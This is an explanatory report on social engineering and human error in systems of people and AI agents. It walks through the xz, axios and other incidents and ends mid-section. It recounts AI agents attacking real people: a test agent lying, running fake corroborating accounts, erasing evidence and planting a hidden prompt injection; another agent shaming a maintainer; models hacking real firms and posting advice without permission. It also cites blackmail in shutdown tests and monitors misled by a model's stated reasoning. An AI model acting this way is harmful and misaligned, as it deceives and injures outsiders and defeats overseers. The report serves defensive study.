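# Social engineering and human error in systems of people and learning agents

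## People as parts of systems of learning agents

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something unsafe, instead of breaking in by technical means. Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the task required, and it needs no attacker. Both are old subjects, social engineering in computer security and human error in industrial safety. They now matter for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal. People configure these agents, approve their actions, act on their advice and give the feedback they learn from. An attacker can deceive any of these people, and they can also make mistakes on their own. The agents may then spread the effects further than the person could have alone.

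In a hypothetical small importing firm, Ruth pays the bills and gives her instructions to an assistant agent. The assistant divides the work between two worker agents, one that reads mail from suppliers and picks out the invoices, and another that prepares bank transfers. The workers share a memory file, where each records what it has found out, such as a supplier's account number or the fact that Ruth never queries freight charges. Both read the file before starting a task. Tom, a clerk at one of the suppliers, writes to the firm about his invoices and may not know that software reads his letters first.

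Ruth is an operator, a person who configures, supervises or approves the work of agents. Tom is a participant, a person who deals with the agents without running them. Other participants include customers, volunteers who maintain software that an agent is trying to change, and people paid to rate an agent's answers. The workers are learning agents, because their behaviour changes with experience. In this system the experience is stored in the memory file; in others it comes through training or feedback.

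*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses the term multi-agent system only for a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. This report counts Ruth and Tom as parts of the system too. The invoice comes from Tom and the transfer goes through only when Ruth clicks, so a description without them would not explain how money leaves the account.

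### Where a fault can enter

A person can let a fault into such a system at four points, and at each of them with or without someone else's malice.

| What the person does | Deliberate fault | Accidental fault |
|---|---|---|
| Configures access | A caller posing as the bank talks Ruth into giving the payment agent full rights over the account | Ruth means to share one folder of invoices and shares the whole company drive |
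| Approves actions | An attacker sends dozens of small, genuine-looking bills and then one large false one, which Ruth passes like the rest | Ruth allows a transfer with an extra zero in the amount |
| Acts on an agent's advice | A hidden instruction in an invoice leads the assistant to report that a supplier has changed banks, and Ruth alters the standing order herself | The assistant misreads a date and reports a bill as unpaid; Ruth pays it a second time from her own banking screen |
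| Supplies data or feedback | An impostor writes as Tom for weeks, always correctly, until the workers record his address as reliable | Ruth gives a good rating to a summary that she has not read, and the agents keep the method that produced it |

Before a transfer goes out, Ruth receives an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before an agent takes it. When she answers many prompts, most of them harmless, her attention declines. This effect is called approval fatigue, and researchers can look for it in records of everyday use. People also follow bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

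A wrong approval takes effect within seconds, while an overly broad access setting does nothing until an agent uses it, perhaps months later. A false entry in the shared memory has an effect each time a worker reads it, and it reaches the payment agent, which never had contact with the impostor. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads from the part where it began to parts that had no contact with its cause.

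Cascades can also happen without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a small experiment in which GPT-3.5, now an old language model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After every rewrite, it answered the same ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Losing about six per cent of the remaining facts at each rewrite is enough to produce that fall. Newer models may well lose less each time, but a long enough chain of rewrites would lose as much overall.

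Some faults develop gradually. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, sort the risks of working with AI by stage: task division, interaction, feedback, and long-term adoption. A risk in the last stage is that people who have long delegated a task lose the skill to judge it, so Ruth's checks could get worse over the years even if no single check was a blunder. Ahmed and colleagues built their scheme from existing literature across several professions and leave the links they draw between the risks for later studies to test.

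### Who or what causes it

Suppose that 40,000 euros have left the firm's account for an address nobody there recognises. At least four histories fit.

In one of them an outsider deceived Ruth directly. *Defining and Fortifying Against Cognitive Vulnerabilities in Social Engineering* (Abdelrahman, Alt and colleagues), the report of a November 2023 research seminar, lists the usual channels: phishing by e-mail, vishing by telephone, smishing by text message, and impersonation of somebody the victim trusts. Its general definition of social engineering covers any act that influences someone's action, whether or not the action is good for that person, so a doctor's advice would count. The narrower sense used here requires deception or pressure and an unsafe result.

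Or the attacker never spoke to Ruth and went through her assistant. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If the assistant then gives Ruth false information, she is a victim of agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker compromises a user's own agent and deceives the user through it. Ruth has learned to be wary of strangers, but this message comes from the program she works with all day.

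In a third history, no outsider is involved. The payment agent's task was to clear all invoices by Friday, Ruth held one back, and the agent pressed her until she gave in. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite laboratory evidence for this kind of behaviour. In controlled experiments by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, models including Claude Opus faced a simulated shutdown and wrote blackmail messages to their human supervisors. Because the setting was artificial, the experiments show that a model can write such a message but not how often one would in ordinary work.

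In the fourth, Ruth typed the account number wrong.

The bank statement looks the same in every case, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue for recording the source of intent because it determines where to intervene. Calling the supplier back on a known number would have stopped the telephone fraud. The firm has to keep strangers' text away from the agent's instructions to prevent prompt injection. The developer of the pushy payment agent has to change what training rewards or what the agent may do. A form that compares the account number with the payee's name could catch the typing error.

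Research on how people decide from experience, which the same work reviews, finds that they rely on a small sample of remembered cases and so give too little weight to rare events. Someone who has made many small gains by following an adviser will tend to keep following, even when the advice carries a small risk of a large loss. People can make this error without anyone planning it, but an attacker can also exploit it by giving good advice at first and misleading them only when an important payment is at stake.

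### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety researchers classified human errors long before there were learning agents to supervise, and most use a division that comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995), a paper on accidents in health care, separates failures of execution from failures of planning. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan, while a mistake is doing what one intended when the plan itself was wrong.

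A slip is a wrong movement or a wrong reading in a familiar task. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, in *Managing human reliability*, gives the example of pressing the wrong button. Ruth makes a slip with an agent when she means to hit "refuse" but hits "allow". A lapse is a failure of memory or attention, such as when she gives the payment agent wider rights for one afternoon and forgets to take them back.

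Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. In a rule-based mistake, a person applies a rule where it does not fit. Ruth's rule is to approve anything from a supplier the firm has paid before, but the rule fails when a thief takes over that supplier's mailbox. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no ready rule and reasons from a wrong understanding of the situation. For example, Ruth deletes a conversation with the assistant because she believes this also clears what the workers stored in their shared memory.

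Violations are deliberate. The firm requires a telephone check of every new account number, but late on a Friday Ruth skips it, not necessarily meaning any harm. *Understanding human failure*, a toolkit for workplaces, distinguishes routine violations, which have become normal practice, from situational ones, which are prompted by the conditions of the job, and exceptional ones. Reason attributes errors to how people handle information and violations to motivation. He also argues that each type needs its own remedy and that none will eliminate human fallibility.

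A second "are you sure?" box from an agent may catch a slip, but it does little against a mistake, since a person who believes a false story will confirm it twice. Training can improve people's rules and knowledge, but even experienced and well-trained people have slips and lapses.

Social engineering fits into Reason's scheme as a cause of unsafe acts rather than another type of them. A deceived victim typically makes a mistake by doing what would be right if the false information were true. Pressure tends to produce violations, because the victim knows the rule but breaks it to escape a threat or meet a deadline.

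Reason also distinguishes active failures, which have immediate effects, from latent ones, which remain in the organisation until something triggers them. Ruth's forgotten access rights are a latent failure. When an agent uses them, an investigator will see the agent's action first and may never trace it back to when Ruth granted them. The opposite mistake, blaming only the person, is at least as common. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes "human error" as a label that people attach after the event to behaviour that tools, tasks and surroundings helped to produce. The number of human errors counted in incident reports therefore depends partly on how far back each investigator traced the causes.

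### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, by what means, and what the defence has to protect. Earlier work on multi-agent systems mostly limited the threat model to software and left people to other branches of security. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues extend it to include anything that can affect the agents. A poisoned model update, a compromised channel between agents and a phishing attack on a developer or operator belong in the same threat model because each can put the whole system at risk. The system's security then depends partly on things that inspecting the code would not reveal, such as whether operators have the time and mandate to review what agents produce, or whether deceptive agents have already led them to trust too much.

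They argue for this wider boundary on the grounds that security is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe can make up an unsafe system. In the importing firm, the mail agent reads strangers' text but cannot make payments, while the payment agent can make payments but does not read strangers' text directly. A tester who examines either agent alone finds nothing wrong, but a stranger's text can still trigger a payment through the agents' shared memory.

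Spera (2026) gives a proof of this pattern in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. He lists a system's capabilities together with rules of the form "if all of these are present, that one becomes available". To find the closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, he applies every rule whose conditions are met until nothing new appears. Let r stand for reading strangers' text, p for making payments and f for the forbidden outcome, with the single rule that r and p together yield f. Then cl({r}) = {r} and cl({p}) = {p}, so an agent with only r and an agent with only p are each safe alone, but together they can reach f, because cl({r, p}) = {r, p, f}. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot express this rule, so a check based on such a diagram will miss it.

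Spera lets a capability stand for a process that involves a person, so Ruth is easy to add. Suppose the rule for the forbidden outcome, f, requires her approval, a, as well as r and p. The system cannot reach f as long as she withholds a. An attacker now needs her approval too, but if the attacker can obtain it by deception, a joins the set and the closure contains f again.

Spera notes that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have studied the combining of privileges for decades. He found joint requirements in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. Most of those combinations are presumably harmless. The figure indicates how often a pairwise check could not describe the task, not how often systems are unsafe.

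*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about behaviour instead of permissions. The paper constructs two numbered families of agents, each of which is safe on every input when it runs alone. Agent i of the first family and agent j of the second are unsafe together exactly when i = j, so the danger is a property of the pair. If the agents have bounded contexts, a check will finish, because if a dangerous call ever happens, one happens within the first Nⁿ steps, where n is the number of agents and N is the number of values one agent's context can take. With three agents and N = 1,000, that limit is already a billion steps.

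Theorems like these prove that bad combinations exist but don't show how often they occur. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that measured one case, in which an adversary split the job of writing vulnerable code between two models. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with safeguards, was given the parts that were hard but looked harmless, and a weaker Llama 2 model with its safeguards removed was given the rest. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, while the two together succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

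*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, goes further and treats the pattern of connections between agents as the main determinant of safety, ahead of the quality of the models. The proofs don't support a claim that strong. The paper's useful observation here is that, in a cascade, early judgments pass down a chain of agents whether or not they are correct. If Ruth makes the early judgment, the agents after her may agree with it without checking it.

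### The OWASP category

"Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" is the ninth entry in the Top 10 for agentic applications, published on 9 December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP (2025) says the list had more than 100 contributors. The post that launched it, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, explains the entry in terms of confident, polished explanations that mislead operators into approving harmful actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds the extraction of sensitive data from users who trust an agent too much. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* interprets the entry as covering unsafe designs as well as attackers, so it would also include a persuasive agent that is wrong without anyone attacking it.

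The category therefore covers the compromised assistant and, on a generous reading, the pushy payment agent. It excludes the criminal who phones Ruth and the account number she mistypes, because neither depends on trust in an agent. Poisoned memory, cascading failures and rogue agents have their own entries, and one incident could fall under several. The launch post presents all ten entries as drawn from experience. It names an actual incident for six of them but none for this one, so any real examples have to come from other sources.

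### Kinds of evidence

Incident reports can show whether and how a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or undisclosed. Records of everyday use do show frequencies, such as how many prompts people approve, but a high approval rate does not prove carelessness unless someone has determined which prompts they should have refused.

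Researchers study what causes people to make mistakes by running experiments that vary one condition and hold the rest steady, usually with volunteers who don't have their own money at stake. Trials of protective measures test whether a warning, a permission scheme or a training course reduces the harm, and how much time or useful work people lose to it. Researchers use formal models to work out what would follow if people behaved according to stated assumptions. A model can compute the firm's losses or compare two approval schemes given the rate at which Ruth approves bad transfers, but that rate has to come from observation.

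## Incidents in which people were deceived or pressured

The best-documented incidents come from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it and discuss proposed changes in public, so investigators can often read the messages an attacker sent. An outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Merged code reaches everyone who installs the next release, often through automatic updates. An attacker who deceives one maintainer can therefore reach thousands of machines whose owners have never heard of the project. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

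### xz Utils, 2021 to 2024

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. For years one developer, Lasse Collin, looked after it in his spare time. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. The following spring other accounts, among them "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", turned up on the project's mailing list to complain that patches waited too long and that Collin should bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and was publishing releases.

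In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux distributions, the program that accepts remote logins also loads part of xz, so the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, which someone reading the source code would be unlikely to check.

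Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring performance on a test machine. Remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. Test versions of several Linux distributions had already included the backdoored releases, but the main stable versions had not.

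Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or proved that the complaining accounts belonged to the same person or group. People suspect they did because of the accounts' timing and because they left so little trace elsewhere. In Reason's terms, Collin's decision to hand over work to Jia Tan was a mistake, not a slip.

### The axios package, March 2026

The xz attacker spent more than two years earning a position of trust. The attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests, took about two weeks because the attackers set out to steal the lead maintainer's account.

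*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces parts of a post-mortem by Jason Saayman, the maintainer. Saayman wrote that someone contacted him posing as the founder of a company, having copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a workspace on the chat service Slack, which had channels carrying the company's LinkedIn posts and what he now presumes were fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. He then joined a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, apparently with a group of people, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. The attackers used it to get his credentials for npm, the registry from which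 developers download JavaScript packages.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the last step from his own habits. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, he writes that he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" to everything so as not to join late. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the campaign to UNC1069, a North Korean group, and Saayman noted that the method matched one Google had already documented. He did not explain how the attackers produced the founder's likeness, so the case is not evidence that they used AI.

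The first malicious version of axios went out at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second at around 01:00. Outsiders detected the attack at about the same time and filed warnings on the project's page, which the attacker used Saayman's account to delete. At 01:38 another axios collaborator proposed marking the versions as unsafe, told the community about the deleted warnings and contacted npm. Datadog (2026), a monitoring company that had to deal with the attack in several of its own components, reports that this collaborator did not have permission to revoke the stolen account's access. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

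### An agent in a British government test, July 2026

In the next case, an agent sent the messages, and no person had told it to deceive anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them tasks in a simulated company network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, but those errors are more relevant to the study of operators' mistakes than to what happened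 next to the people outside.

According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the security company Socket, the worst run lasted 34.5 hours. The Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words from the exercise's fictional setting, and chance matches led it to two developers with no connection to AISI. It then worked from the false assumption that an automatic update would carry any malicious code it got into one developer's project into the simulated network.

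The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent studied the history of myNetwork, a program for scanning networks, to estimate when its target would be online. Using an account called miraholt31, it then submitted a working bug fix with a hidden component that would download malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, found the request while looking for projects to help with. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, and he wanted a better portfolio. He posted a public warning that the request contained malware. Two users then argued in detail that he was wrong, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters interview with him. The agent ran both accounts. The first denied that its code downloaded or executed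 anything. The second posed as an ordinary myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found it harmless, and the first account then thanked it for its independent verification.

Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to post from the second account a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

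SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts answered him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and found that he had been right. He told Reuters that he had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

After it was exposed, the agent rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence and described the malware as an accidental leftover from private testing. It also swapped in new malicious code, and The Record reports that it arranged more fake endorsements. Meanwhile, it privately sent the two developers five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malware and three contained arguments for accepting the code. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. The agent also planted instructions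 for coding assistants such as Claude Code in a comment invisible on the ordinary web page. This prompt injection could have reached a maintainer through the maintainer's own agent.

The maintainer closed the request because it contained malware. AISI found out independently when its security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

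*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the maintainer could have ended the campaign by convincing the agent that a real person was on the other end. The AISI team took the agent's summary of its work just before the attack, edited it to add evidence that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach anyone. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the team added a section instructing Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

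The original run contained the same kind of bad inference. The repository held a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from such a file that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human developer who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. Because the experiments presented evidence in an edited summary, they do not show how the agent would have responded to a plea from a person in a live conversation.

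### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

Five months earlier, another agent had pressured a maintainer without hiding that it was an agent. It was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running personal agents. On 10 February 2026 it submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library that scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

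The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. It had searched his contributions to the project for material to make him look like a hypocrite, and it speculated that he felt threatened by AI. It also linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion. Shambaugh and his colleagues explained their policy and kept the request closed, and the agent later published an apology. Shambaugh has described the episode as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It failed with him, but he thinks a similar attack could work on somebody with more to hide or less support.

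The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. The operator said the agent was an experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and that they had sent it only short messages, had not asked for the attack and had not read the post before it went out. The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. No outsider has verified this story, and an anonymous operator has an obvious motive to play down their part. If it is true, the operator created a latent failure by giving the agent combative instructions and almost no supervision, which did no harm until a maintainer turned the agent down.

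### False corroboration and tired volunteers

In three of the four cases, the target heard from several people who seemed unconnected. On the xz mailing list, they made Collin feel that he was failing his users. In the axios case, they made the fake company appear to have employees who socialized. The second account used against Demir answered a specific accusation, which turned a dispute between two strangers into two against one.

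An attacker can add an extra voice with very little effort, particularly when an agent writes it, and an honest reader naturally counts it as another witness. Demir got out of this by running the code, a check that did not depend on how many people vouched for it. Freund's discovery similarly did not depend on the reputation Jia Tan had built up, because the login delay was there on his machine. Gooding argues more generally that a single agent could produce and coordinate many of the signals maintainers use to judge a contribution, including the contributor's history and feedback from the community.

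Collin had told the mailing list that he was exhausted, and his exhaustion made him easier to pressure. The matplotlib maintainers had colleagues' support but still had to spend time writing careful replies to a program. Gooding warns that projects already short of people may struggle if agents repeat such a campaign across many repositories at once, but this is a forecast. In the AISI case, one agent spent a day and a half on two developers and got nothing merged.

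In the two refusals that worked, at myNetwork and matplotlib, the maintainer had a definite request to consider and a reason to turn it down, which was evidence of malware in one case and a project policy in the other. Saayman was never asked to decide whether to release malicious code, because he thought he was updating his meeting software. Collin could have refused, but he thought he was being offered help.

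Luck also mattered. Demir found the malicious request because he needed something to put on his résumé. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Vigilance is also of limited use without authority. In the axios incident, the collaborator who raised the alarm could not shut the attacker out.

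### A proposed category for these attacks

Before the 2026 cases, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, proposed the name "AI supply chain social engineering" for attacks like these. They suggest adding it to an OWASP guide for people who design multi-agent systems, which is separate from the Top 10 list. They think the guide covers such attacks only in part, because it leaves out AI-based social engineering of the people on whom AI supply chains depend. Their example is the large-scale, long-term manipulation or blackmail of open-source maintainers, like the xz Utils attack but with disinformation or AI-generated messages.

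The proposal belongs to work that, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, aims to characterise threats that multi-agent systems make possible before anyone has seen many of them. None of the later cases closely matches the example. The myNetwork campaign consisted of AI-generated messages to maintainers, but it was short and narrow, and a network scanner is not especially part of the AI supply chain. The matplotlib agent attacked a maintainer's reputation without first making a blackmail threat. The axios attackers manipulated a maintainer, but nothing in Saayman's account shows that AI wrote their messages.

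Defining a category by its use of AI also poses a practical difficulty, because the target may be unable to tell whether AI was used. Demir was sure he was arguing with a human and learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. Maintainers need defences that work whether a human or an AI is writing to them, and investigators can apply the label afterwards.

### Why incident reports cannot give rates

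These cases don't show how often maintainers yield to pressure. Some may have ignored a flattering invitation like the one Saayman received, and others may have accepted one and not yet know they were deceived. An engineer who happened to be measuring logins on his machine found the xz backdoor because it slowed them down. A better-written backdoor might still be in place and unreported.

Reports of incidents are also biased toward those that happened in public. The argument over myNetwork took place on an open page, so Reuters could check Demir's story against archived messages. A maintainer who gives in to a private threat leaves no such record and has little reason to publicize what happened.

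AISI's data are unusually complete because it reviewed every run, 212,840 messages in all. It reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the affected runs were 9 of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21 per cent, and 1 of 35 for Sol, or about 3 per cent. These percentages may not reflect the models' tendencies to misbehave. The Hacker News notes that AISI does not present the split as a comparison and has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

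The affected runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained campaign. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

Searching old records helps a little, because it can turn up cases that nobody noticed when they happened. AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). That search covers only agents that AISI itself was running.

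The same problem undermines comparisons between people and agents. Human attackers got what they wanted from the maintainers of xz and axios, while both of AISI's agents failed, but these cases don't show that people are still the more dangerous manipulators. The xz and axios attacks became famous because they succeeded, and thousands of failed human attempts may have gone unrecorded. The agents' failures are on record because AISI kept every message and published the result.

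## Incidents in which people made mistakes

On 30 July 2026, five days before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed a more damaging case than the misconfigured tasks in AISI's test. While Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills, the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. This happened because people at two companies had set up the tests wrongly, not because an outsider had deceived anyone. The models worked in the faulty setup for hours.

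### An open connection and a false sentence

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models before their release, built the environments. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and writes that neither knew about the connection until July.

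The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular points out that the instructions for one exercise included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and that nobody told the models to go anywhere else. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who gives an address may assume that it rules out all others and not write that down.

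Irregular's engineers made a second error in the same exercise. They chose a name for the fictional target company and checked that no real company or website used it, but missed a little-known domain. Irregular attributes this to "human oversight". In four runs, a model that had trouble reaching the simulated target found the real company and treated it as the target.

The two companies don't quite agree on how many evaluation scenarios had the fault. Irregular traces it to one, while Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the clash of names explains only one incident, and the connection was open in several scenarios. Neither post identifies the faulty setting or the person who chose it. Irregular adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. That may help explain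 the misunderstanding, because an open connection would have looked wrong only to someone who knew what Anthropic had written in the prompt.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, and only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest of which it dated to April, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two breached organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either. The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January, which meant the mistake had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

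The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the period in question.

### What the models contributed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a follow-up on 9 September. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

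Anthropic's researchers, like AISI's team, reran Mythos 5 with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, when the model stopped. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident, without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

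Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. That may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

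Anthropic then simulated a misconfigured task like the one Mythos 5 had faced, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

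People had also shaped the model's part in the failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle prevents it from finishing a task. It trained the other without these exercises and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, made on imperfect information, that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

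### The missing barriers

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the mistake while it was still harmless.

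Irregular gives several reasons why the problem was hard to spot later. A hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver results.

A second AI model reading the transcripts might not have helped. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it treated the model's written explanation, that everything was simulated, as true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its inputs, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

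Anthropic now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of saying that the model has no access. If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies even though the model has access.

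### The same contractor at other companies

Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, quotes a Meta spokesman who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", a contractor, for giving the model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet. Anthropic, by contrast, had described a misunderstanding between two parties and wrote that it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular, and promised a full account once it had the facts.

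OpenAI had reported a breach earlier that week during a test by the contractor Irregular, and CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's tests. Google made a disclosure about Irregular's testing in September. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) treats the cases as a problem for the outside firms that developers rely on.

The number of disclosures is a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because one error at a shared contractor can appear in several companies' records. Irregular's spokesperson told Griffin and Metz that Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment as Anthropic's. Each company needs its own check of the environment to catch what the contractor has missed.

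### Wrong advice at Meta, March 2026

In the tests, agents acted directly on other computers. In an incident inside Meta in March 2026, an agent contributed to a failure just by answering a question.

The news site The Information first reported the case. A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and another engineer asked an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's permission. The advice was wrong, but the employee who had asked followed it. For about two hours, the resulting change let engineers see large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

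Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson stressed that the agent had only replied, that a notice identified the reply as automated, and that the exposure would not have happened if the employee had checked further.

The agent's error led an employee to change the controls that decide who can see data. Restricting the agent's own access would not have prevented this, because the employee supplied the access. Requiring the engineer to approve the answer before it appeared could have prevented the change. So could requiring a second person to review any step that opened sensitive data to more people before it took effect.

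The public accounts don't establish what the employee saw or checked, so they don't show whether this was automation bias. Someone might have followed the same bad advice if a colleague had given it.

### A deleted course platform, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. He published a detailed account of how he lost its production database, the live one students were using, while working with the coding agent Claude Code.

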